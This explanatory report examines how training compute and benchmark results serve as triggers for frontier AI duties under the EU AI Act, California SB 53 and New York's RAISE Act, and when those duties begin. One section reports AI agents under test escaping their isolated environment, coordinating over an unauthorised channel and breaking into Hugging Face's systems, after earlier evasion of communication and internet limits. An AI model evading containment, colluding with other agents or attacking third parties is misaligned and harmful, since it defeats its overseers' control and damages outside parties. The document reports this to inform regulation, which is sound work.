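# Benchmark results as triggers for AI regulation when a model's capabilities are not yet known

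## Why would a rule have to apply before a model's capabilities are known?

Rules for the most capable AI models usually rest on a trigger, a measurable fact about a model that brings its developer's legal duties into force. The trigger may be the amount of computation used to train the model or the model's performance on tests of what it can do. Governments worry about abilities, such as finding unknown security flaws in software or guiding a novice towards a biological weapon, and tests measure these more directly than computation does. But a developer can run the decisive tests only once the model exists, and some of the harm that lawmakers want to prevent can happen before then.

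An AI model is a program that gets its behaviour from training on examples instead of from rules a programmer wrote. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers (billions or trillions in the largest models) that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that governments initiated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, calls a model general-purpose if it can perform a variety of tasks instead of specialising in one.

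Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, it might consist of several hundred faulty programs, with a point for each one the model repairs. Capability means what a model can do when competent people prompt and equip it, which may be more than it usually does. A model that refuses to write attack code may still be able to write it. A threshold is a line above which a duty applies, and lawmakers can set it at an amount of compute or a level of capability. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) includes the adequacy of safeguards in its definition of a capability threshold, but notes that other people use the term for the ability alone. The narrower sense suits a legal trigger better because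 it separates what a model can do from what its developer must then do about it.

### What anyone can know at each stage

Before training a model, a developer settles its design, the data and the number of chips, and can then estimate how much compute the training will take. A regulator can have the same estimate if the law requires the developer to share it. At this stage there is no model to test. The developer can extrapolate from its earlier models, but Bengio and colleagues caution that developers cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge in a new one. Every control is still available, including delaying the training run until security has improved. There is also a plan to inspect, because a leading system now costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch and developers do not spend that much without one.

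Pre-training, the first large training run, comes next. The developer trains the model on an immense quantity of text, images or sound for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The developer can now count compute as it is used, rather than estimate it beforehand. Engineers can test snapshots of the unfinished model, but a low score on a snapshot does not rule out a high score later. Securing the weights is the most pressing control at this stage, because they are worth stealing from the first usable snapshot onwards.

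In post-training, the developer makes the base model useful by training it further on selected examples and by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a good score. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 capability gains have come increasingly from this stage and from letting a model use more computation while it answers. A test of the base model therefore misses a growing share of the final model's capabilities. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specification, so they learn what it can do gradually, from tests of versions they may be about to change. They also train models as agents, which use tools such as a web browser to pursue a goal over many steps. An agent can act on other computers before its training ends, so isolating and monitoring the training environment is itself a control.

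Then the company's own staff start to use the model, usually weeks or months before its public release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launch. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026 and announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April. It then gave access to a small set of cybersecurity partners and did not plan a general release, because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Internal models can also be more dangerous than the later public versions, since staff sometimes use variants without the usual safety filters and often connect them to sensitive systems such as the company's code and training infrastructure.

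By this time the developer can run thorough capability tests, but outsiders see very little. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix et al., 2025), a primer on internal deployment, found that governance of the practice appeared to be absent. Laws in the EU, California and New York have since touched on it, yet *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) still describes policymakers as ill-equipped to measure or govern the risks because they lack information. Definitions are part of the problem. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) argues that current rules blur the line between "research", which they exempt, and "deployment", which they regulate, so a company can use a model in its daily operations without meeting any of the obligations. The controls that could work at this stage are limits on who may use the model and for what, and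 monitoring of that use, but a regulator cannot ask for them without knowing that the model exists.

Most people imagine safety rules applying at release. By then the developer has a finished model and a set of test results, and can decide which customers get access, which requests the system blocks, and whether users reach the model through the company's servers or download the weights. A company that keeps the weights can still filter requests or withdraw the service later. Once it publishes the weights, nobody can recall them, and anyone with a copy can try to remove its safeguards.

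A model's capabilities can also increase after its last test, because developers and users fine-tune released models (train them further for a particular purpose) and build software around them that supplies memory, planning and tools. A developer that still controls access can test again after each change and tighten its conditions. Once people have downloaded the model, however, even a perfectly accurate new test comes too late to change who has it.

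### Controls that cannot wait for a final test

A control is useless if the evidence that triggers it arrives after the event it should prevent. Tests before release come early enough to prevent harms that customers cause. They also come early enough to trigger conditions on release, provided the developer finishes them before publishing anything. Tests come too late to trigger limits on internal use if staff have already had the model for a month. The developer has to secure the weights earliest of all, before pre-training produces anything valuable and so before anyone can test the finished model.

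The argument from theft depends on which risks a company can reverse. METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, observes in a footnote to *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that a company can end the misuse of a service by taking the model offline, and can end the risks of internal use by stopping that use. Stopping a training run does not end the risk of theft, because the weights remain and somebody may steal them. A thief could also take a model before it is finished. Bengio and colleagues rate pre-training as highly compute-intensive and post-training as only moderately so. Someone who steals a base model therefore already has the result of most of the computation and can try to do the rest. After that, the original developer's tests have no bearing on what the thief does.

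Delaney and colleagues think that outsiders would find an internal model no easier to steal than one in public service, and possibly harder. The risk of outside theft in any given week may therefore be no higher before release than after it, but the exposure starts months earlier, and insiders have access throughout. METR regards testing before release as probably necessary and as a good defence against criminal customers, and does not want developers to give it up. But it objects that many AI companies' own safety policies, and past work by outside evaluators including METR itself, concentrate on such testing. That approach suits cars and medical devices, where the main danger is to the consumer, but METR compares powerful AI with the work of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, which must have strong security long before they have a product. The 16 companies that signed the Frontier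 AI Safety Commitments at Seoul in 2024 accepted that risks need attention before release. They agreed to assess risks across a model's whole life, including, as appropriate, before and during training.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 says the company had disabled certain safeguards so that the results would reflect true capability. Agents escaped their isolated environment and reached the public internet on 8 July, then compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI attributes much of the activity to a research prototype that it never intended to release. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026),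 in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised channel and that about 700 of them joined the attack. These counts are approximate because the investigators had only six days on OpenAI's premises and relied on AI tools to read the records, which they say were often unreliable. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents had already evaded restrictions on communication and internet access during training runs in May and June, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. A duty that began at release would never have applied to the prototype, and one that began when the test results were available would have come after the break-in. An earlier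 duty would have helped only if it had led to better containment, since OpenAI already believed that its test environment was secure.

### Early evidence, late evidence and the cost of error

A regulator has to choose between acting early on poor evidence and waiting for better evidence. Developers can state their planned training compute before training begins, but the figure is a weak guide to what the model will be able to do. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, agents running on the prototype drove the attack, even though OpenAI describes the prototype as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved. The difference may lie in persistence as much as in skill, but an official who knew only the size of the two models would have had no reason to treat them differently. Benchmark results are closer to measuring the abilities that lawmakers care about, but they are available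 only later, and performance in tests is an unreliable guide to behaviour in real use. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench rules that do not work, while those who wait for firm data may leave society exposed.

Distinguishing triggers by their purpose eases the dilemma somewhat. Some triggers start scrutiny by requiring the developer to notify an authority, assess the risks or run tests. Others determine which safeguards the developer must adopt, such as guarding the weights against better-equipped thieves or withholding a function from the public. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed in autumn 2024 (166 of the 379 they invited) generally favoured separate thresholds for separate purposes. They disagreed about the role of training compute but widely agreed that it should not be the sole basis for deciding that a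 system poses an unacceptable risk. The questionnaire did not ask whether thresholds are a suitable tool, so the answers are better evidence about how to design them than about whether to have them.

Any trigger can produce a false alarm, where a duty falls on a model that lacks the dangerous ability, or a miss, where a model that has the ability escapes the duty. Suppose developers train twenty large models in a year, and three turn out to be able to attack well-defended computer systems. A compute threshold low enough to cover all twenty would produce seventeen false alarms and no misses. A demanding test that flags two of the three and no other models would produce one miss and no false alarms.

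Which is better depends on what the rule requires. If it requires a notification and a round of tests, seventeen false alarms take up some staff time and money, while a miss means that nobody outside the company examines a dangerous model. If it keeps a product off the market, seventeen false alarms would be a heavy burden, and the regulator needs evidence about the particular model first. Crude early measures are therefore easier to defend for starting scrutiny, while test results are easier to defend for deciding which safeguards to require.

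Security for the model's weights is an exception to this division. It is a safeguard, but the developer must have it in place before anyone can run the tests that would justify the expense, which is high at the level needed to stop a determined state. A law can require this security based on a compute figure or a forecast, but then some developers will pay to protect harmless models. If the law instead waits for test results, a dangerous model may be stolen first.

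## Which measures do existing laws use, and when do their duties begin?

The EU, California and New York all use training compute to decide which developers owe the heaviest duties. Only the EU's AI Act also includes benchmark results in its legal test, where they have so far served mainly as evidence a developer can use to contest its classification. The laws differ more in when their duties begin. In the EU, a developer may have to notify the authorities before training starts, while several of the American duties begin only when it releases a model or an incident occurs.

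### How the EU classifies a model

The AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, has two tiers of duties for developers of general-purpose AI models, whom it calls providers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally place a model in the first tier if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Its provider must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The rule has exceptions in both directions. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech.

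The second tier, which is the one that matters for dangerous capabilities, covers models with "systemic risk". This means a risk that comes from high-impact capabilities, has a significant effect on the EU market and can spread at scale to products built on the model. Providers of these models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware from cyber attack.

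Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose AI model can be classified as having systemic risk in two ways. Under Article 51(1)(a), a model qualifies if suitable technical methods, including "indicators and benchmarks", show that it has high-impact capabilities. Under Article 51(1)(b), it qualifies if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. Article 51(2) adds a presumption that a model meets the first condition once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds, and to add benchmarks and indicators, when the state of the art requires it. The Commission does this by delegated act, which is secondary legislation that it drafts and that Parliament or the Council can block.

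Legally, then, capability is the criterion and compute is only evidence of it. The drafters explained why they needed that evidence in a recital, one of the numbered explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. *Recital 111*, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's unofficial copy, says that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market. It calls compute "one of the relevant approximations" for capability and describes the figure as an initial threshold that benchmarks should supplement. It also says that any threshold or benchmark should strongly predict a model's generality, capabilities and risk.

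The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities makes it hard to set a benchmark threshold. Article 3(64) defines them as capabilities that equal or surpass those of "the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The level therefore rises as other models improve, and the Commission confirms in its guidelines that it is not fixed. A score that put a model among the most advanced in 2024 may no longer do so two years later. The Act does not name a benchmark, a passing score or the number of models that count as "most advanced". Researchers have proposed a formula for turning scores into a threshold, but under the current Act a provider can check its model only against the compute figure.

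The guidelines state in a footnote that, unless a delegated act adds another trigger, a provider must notify the Commission only if it crosses the 10^25 threshold or a separate compute threshold for modifying a model that already has high-impact capabilities. On the Commission's reading, a company whose smaller model matched the best in the world on every test would therefore have no duty to notify, although the wording of Article 51(1)(a) seems to cover that model.

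The Commission can close that gap by designating the model itself, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Springflod's *Annex XIII Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models* (2024), a consultancy's copy of the annex, lists seven things for the Commission to take into account:

- the number of parameters (the adjustable weights);
- the quality or size of the dataset;
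- the training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time or energy;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles;
- benchmarks and evaluations, including its autonomy and the tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market, which the Commission presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access;
- the number of registered end-users.

The provider knows the first four early on. Benchmark results are available only once there is a working model, and the two measures of reach only once it has customers. Designation therefore works well for a model that turns out to be more capable or more widely used than its compute suggested, but poorly for one that might do harm before release. The duties apply as soon as the Commission informs the provider of its decision, and the provider must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment.

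### Notice before training

The Act's duty to notify begins much earlier for models above the compute threshold. The European Commission's *Article 52*, from the same official collection, requires notice "without delay" and within two weeks after the provider meets the requirement "or it becomes known that it will be met". The duty can therefore begin before the model meets the requirement, based on the provider's plans. *Recital 112*, in a copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that training takes considerable planning and that providers allocate computing resources in advance, so they can know before training ends that they will cross the threshold.

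The Commission therefore says providers should estimate the total compute before starting the large pre-training run, since planning comes first. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the two weeks for giving notice begin. If it does not, providers must keep tracking actual and expected compute use throughout the model's life, in case later training takes the total over the threshold. The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method.

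The guidelines offer two methods and accept others. A provider can multiply the number of chips, the seconds they run, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that peak the chips actually achieve:

C = N × L × H × U

Suppose a company plans to run 20,000 chips for 90 days, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, at 40% of that peak. The total comes to about 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly six times the EU threshold. The other method starts from the model's design. For many large language models the compute is approximately

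C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

Providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data (training examples written by another model). If a provider generates 100 examples and keeps the best ten, it counts the compute used to generate all 100. It need not count tests, failed experiments that only its staff learned from, or the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning. It also does not count the training of the "parent" model in distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. A distilled model can therefore inherit abilities from compute that is not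 included in its total.

The Commission accepts an estimate if the provider honestly believes it is accurate to within 30%. A company that expects to use 9 × 10^24 FLOP is below the 10^25 threshold, but the true figure could be 30% higher, at 1.17 × 10^25, which is above it. The duty to keep monitoring covers that case, but only after training has begun.

The guidelines can be read as starting the weightier duties at either of two points, and the two-week notice does not settle which. Under the guidelines, a provider becomes subject to these duties when its model meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a). In the example above, a steady run would pass 10^25 FLOP after about 15 of its 90 days. But the guidelines also require providers to assess and mitigate systemic risk throughout a model's life cycle, which they treat as beginning at the start of the large pre-training run. A company that has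 already told the Commission it will cross the threshold would be unwise to treat those 15 days as exempt. On either reading, its security duty begins long before release, early enough to protect most of the snapshots a thief might want.

### Contesting the classification with forecast scores

A provider can use benchmark results to argue in its notification, under Article 52(2), that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Under the guidelines, it can argue either that the model does not or will not have high-impact capabilities, or that the model has them but still presents no systemic risk. For the first argument, the provider should submit what it knows about the model's current or expected capabilities, which can include "actual or forecasted benchmark results". The guidelines mention scaling analyses, which extrapolate from smaller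 models to larger ones, as a possible basis for forecasts.

The timetable makes forecasts more important than this wording suggests. A company that wants to contest the classification submits its arguments with the notification, which may be due before training starts. At that point there are no actual results, so the company can only offer a prediction, supported by information such as the model's architecture and planned data.

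Such a company also has an interest in predicting low scores, and the procedure counters this in several ways. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its evidence must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission will give the planned compute more weight the further it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Promised safeguards do not help the provider's case, because the model still has the risk they are meant to contain. Filing the arguments does not suspend any duty, so a slow decision harms the provider more than the public.

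If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. If it accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider. Acceptance is provisional, because the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially or prove to be misleading. Measured scores well above the forecast would presumably count as such a change, so the Commission could correct a decision based on a forecast that was too low. This would still depend on the provider testing the model properly and reporting the result.

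Under the Act, a low forecast score can already release a large model from the duties, but a high forecast score alone cannot bring a smaller model under them.

### Risk tiers and test points in the Code of Practice

The Act requires providers to evaluate their models but does not specify how. Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to models with systemic risk. The Code is voluntary, and its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. It carries less legal weight than a harmonised standard, which is an official technical specification. Companies that follow such a standard are presumed to comply. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission had not yet asked the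 standards bodies to write one for general-purpose models.

Signatories to the chapter write a framework that divides each systemic risk into tiers, defined at least in part by what a model can do. They also estimate when they reasonably expect to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must state their assumptions and uncertainties. This is the closest EU rules come to a general duty to forecast capability, but the forecast covers dates for a company's whole line of models rather than the scores of one planned model.

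The framework must also name and justify the points during a model's life when the company will run lighter tests, in addition to the full assessment before release. The Code suggests defining these points by elapsed time, training compute, stage of development, who has access, how much computation the model may use when answering, or which tools it can operate. A company could, for example, run an automated set of hacking tasks each time training compute doubles, and again before its own staff get access. These tests need not meet the standard of a full evaluation, so repeating them is practical.

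Each company chooses its own tiers, tests and intervals, so two signatories could define the same tier differently, forecast it with different methods, and both comply. That flexibility is reasonable while the science is unsettled, but it means the Code's capability thresholds do not give the regulator one standard for all companies.

### Do the duties reach development and internal use?

All of this assumes that the Act applies to a model before anyone outside the company can use it. The Act's text is less clear about this than the Commission's guidance. The EU can deal with the dangers of internal use and theft only if the Act does apply that early.

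The narrow reading starts with the scope of the AI Act. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, includes this year's amendments. Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act applies to providers "placing on the market" general-purpose models in the Union, which means supplying a model there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it is placed on the market, except testing in real-world conditions. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Together, these provisions suggest that the Act does not cover a model in training until its developer sells it or gives it away.

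The wording of Article 52 weighs against the narrow reading. A duty to notify when it "becomes known" that a model will cross the threshold makes most sense if the Act applies at least in part to unfinished models, and Recital 112 expressly refers to knowing this before training ends. Under Recitals 114 and 115, which the guidelines quote, providers should manage risk and protect the model over its "entire" life cycle. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that providers must notify the Commission "when developing" a model with systemic risk. A defender of the narrow reading can reply that it rests on Article 2(8), and that recitals help to interpret an EU law but cannot override its articles.

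The two readings are easiest to reconcile when the developer means to sell the model. Under the guidelines, companies should give notice if they are training, or planning to train, a model "with a view to placing" it on the market. On this view, the intention to sell brings the development phase under the Act, and the exclusion protects experiments that never lead to a product. This seems the better interpretation, since otherwise the early notice that Parliament and the Council wrote into Article 52 would have very little effect. But the guidelines do not bind providers, and according to their own text, only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation.

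The Act is less clear about models that a company uses only internally. Using a finished model to write the company's software is neither research nor testing in the ordinary sense, so the exclusion in Article 2(8) may not apply. But such use does not place the model on the market either. The Act's concept of "putting into service" includes a company's own use, but Article 3(11) defines it only for AI systems, not models, and only for use in the Union. It would not clearly cover a laboratory in San Francisco whose staff use an unreleased model there. Under Recital 97, a company's own model is exempt from the duties when it serves purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights, but models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

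The guidelines narrow the gap by treating everything the same provider later develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. An internal variant without the usual safety filters would therefore be subject to the same duties as the public version. A separate model that the company never intends to sell would probably not be covered. OpenAI says, for example, that it never meant to release the prototype in the Hugging Face attack. Unless that prototype came from the same pre-training run as a model OpenAI offers in the EU, it is hard to see which provision would have covered it.

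The Commission shows no sign of accepting the narrow view. Its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said in October 2026 that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to the news site Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission was then reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones, to questions about their safety and security measures. Being questioned did not mean that a company had broken the law.

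The Commission can also test its view. The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers started a year later. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models before release, restrict their access to the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Companies that had a model on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make it comply.

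### Has the EU changed its threshold?

The 2026 amendments to the EU AI Act left its compute threshold unchanged. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending regulation of 8 July that entered into force on 27 July, mainly postponed rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the regulation did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still gives 10^25 FLOP in Article 51, marks no amendment to Article 51 or 52, and contains no named benchmark.

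Change is more likely to come through a delegated act, because the Commission can use one without reopening the whole law. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note, seen by the news service MLex in February, that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and the criteria for systemic risk among the items to set aside. If the note is a good guide, the Commission was more willing to change the compute threshold than to define capability.

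Two months later it had promised neither. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update, and that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 FLOP within months. The pressure comes from how the Act defines high-impact capabilities, as those of the most advanced models. Each ordinary model that crosses a fixed threshold therefore makes the presumption less accurate and gives another company a reason to contest it. Raising the threshold would spare those companies, but it would also exempt any smaller model that was dangerous, unless the Commission designated that model or added a capability test.

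### California, New York and Illinois

The American state laws set the threshold ten times higher and attach lighter duties to it. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The run of 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP described above would fall in the EU's second tier but below California's threshold.

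Under SB 53, a company becomes a "frontier developer" once it has started training such a model and has used, or intends to use, that much compute. The law therefore identifies the company early, much as the EU does, but most of its duties depend on a later event. By the time it deploys a new frontier model, the developer must publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. It must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

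The fuller duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Revenue shows which companies can afford to comply, but it is no evidence of what a model can do, so a well-funded start-up with few sales can train a very powerful model under the lighter rules. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk that explains how it sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, secures unreleased weights, and handles risks from internal use. It must also send the state a summary of its assessments of those internal risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and reports in writing to the Office of Emergency Services.

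SB 53 uses compute and revenue to determine which companies must have capability thresholds, then lets each company set its own. The EU's Code of Practice is similar in this respect. SB 53 mentions internal use explicitly, so it is clearer than the AI Act on this point. It requires assessment and disclosure but does not give the state power to approve or forbid such use.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It has to consider whether a company could tell before training or deployment that the law covers it, how simple that would be to determine, and whether an outsider could verify it. Those criteria favour compute over benchmark scores, since a company can calculate compute in advance, while its scores depend on choices made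 during the test. The department can only advise, so the legislature would have to vote on any new threshold.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered companies based on their spending on training compute. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul brought it close to California's law, with the same 10^26 compute threshold and $500 million revenue threshold for large developers. As in California, these developers must publish a safety framework, but they must report safety incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Illinois's SB 315 is a third state measure aimed at frontier AI.

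The 10^26 figure comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, powerful "dual-use" models. Until the department wrote a better definition, the order covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the data was mainly biological sequences. Companies would have had to report their training plans, their security for the weights and the results of adversarial tests. The lower biological threshold was an early attempt to tie compute to a specific danger instead of general ability. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The current federal scheme, Executive Order 14409, starts from cyber capabilities instead of compute.

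The table sets out the main triggers in the order of the laws above.

| Law or code | Measure | When the duty begins | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, first tier | More than 10^23 FLOP, as a guide, with output in language, images or video | When it places the model on the EU market | Document the model, adopt a copyright policy, summarise the training data |
| EU AI Act, notification | More than 10^25 FLOP, used or foreseen | Within two weeks of knowing, possibly before training | Notify the Commission, with any arguments against classification |
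| EU AI Act, second tier | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | When the model meets the condition; the Commission includes development | Evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the weights |
| EU AI Act, designation | Annex XIII criteria, including benchmarks and number of users | When the Commission informs the provider | The same duties as the second tier |
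| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Risk tiers and test points that the company defines | During development and after release | Forecast when it will pass the next tier, run lighter tests at the chosen points |
| California SB 53, all frontier developers | More than 10^26 operations, used or intended | At deployment, or on discovering an incident | Publish a report on the model, report critical incidents within 15 days |
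| California SB 53, large developers | The same, plus revenue above $500 million | Continuously, including during internal use | Publish and follow a risk framework, send the state summaries of internal risks |
| New York RAISE Act, large developers | More than 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | From 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | During development, or on showing an intent to develop | Report training plans, security and test results to the federal government |

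## What does training compute tell a regulator about capability?

Training compute is an input to a model, and the laws above use it as evidence of the model's capabilities. It is good enough to show which models deserve a closer look, but it is a much weaker guide to what a particular model can do. It has become weaker still as developers have found ways to make models more capable without adding much training compute.

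### Estimating compute before a run

The formula C ≈ 6 × P × D estimates training compute (C) from the number of parameters (P) and training tokens (D). The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameter takes about four more.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

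C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the EU threshold and a little over a third of California's.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) gives the same total, with enough detail to check it against the hardware. Meta used 16,384 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second. Training runs typically achieve 20% to 60% of peak speed. At 40%, the run would have taken about 67 days, which fits the usual two to four months. A regulator who knows the size of a cluster and the dates of a run can therefore spot an implausible declared compute total.

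Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They propose having providers report both figures and using the geometric mean. An error of that size could put a model close to a threshold on the wrong side of it, but Llama 3.1 405B is too far above the EU's threshold for its status to change.

### The case for compute as a first filter

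Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute is currently the best measure for finding general-purpose models that deserve scrutiny. It is a single number that a developer can work out early and cheaply. A cloud company can confirm how much compute a customer bought without seeing the customer's data or model.

Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute for a training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26, assuming a chip rental price that they call rather optimistic.

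Heim and Koessler regard training compute's link with capability as its most important feature and perhaps its most controversial. The link depends on "loss", a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Loss falls in a regular way as compute rises, a pattern known as a scaling law, and models with lower loss tend to do better on practical tasks. A developer that keeps its methods fixed and cuts compute will generally get a less capable model. Heim and Koessler point out that the developer might, however, be able to keep the model's score on a particular benchmark low without making the model much less capable. This gives compute a serious advantage over benchmarks wherever a high score would bring burdensome duties.

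Training compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but none of these correlations is perfect. If each were 0.8 and nothing else connected compute with risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5. These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured the whole chain from compute to risk. Models also get worse at some tasks as they grow, at least for a while, and some abilities seem to appear suddenly. Risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself.

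Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk and would use it only as an initial filter. They think a developer whose model crosses the compute threshold should have to notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks, and that the results should then determine most of the safeguards. They accept a few precautions based on compute alone, such as strong security for the weights, if the developer can relax them after showing that the model is safe enough. Other laws already use crude filters. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

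*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, reaches much the same position as Heim and Koessler from a legal angle. It describes the compute threshold as a trigger for further scrutiny rather than an end in itself, and recommends that every law using one include a way to update it. The two papers' agreement is not fully independent, because Lennart Heim co-wrote both of them and the study by Erben and colleagues.

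### Hooker's critique

Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) concludes that the current thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail. Hooker then led Cohere For AI, the research arm of Cohere, which develops language models. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) turns her essay into a short guide for policymakers. The company has an interest in what the rules cover, but others can check most of her evidence because it is public.

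Much of that evidence concerns small models that beat large ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. Aya 23 8B outperformed BLOOM 176B, though it has only 4.5% as many parameters. On a public leaderboard for open models, the best daily scores among models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from an average of 38.59% to 77.15% in two years. Hooker attributes such gains to cleaner data, better training methods and new architectures (the basic designs of the networks). A new architecture can change how much ability a given amount of compute produces, and a threshold that lawmakers based on the old one then no longer indicates the same level of ability.

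However, these comparisons count only parameters, and training compute also depends on the number of training tokens. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, the same as a model with 80 billion parameters trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. A small model that beats a large one may therefore have used as much compute or more. The leaderboard result is harder to explain this way because it shows a large gain at a fixed size, although longer training could account for part of it.

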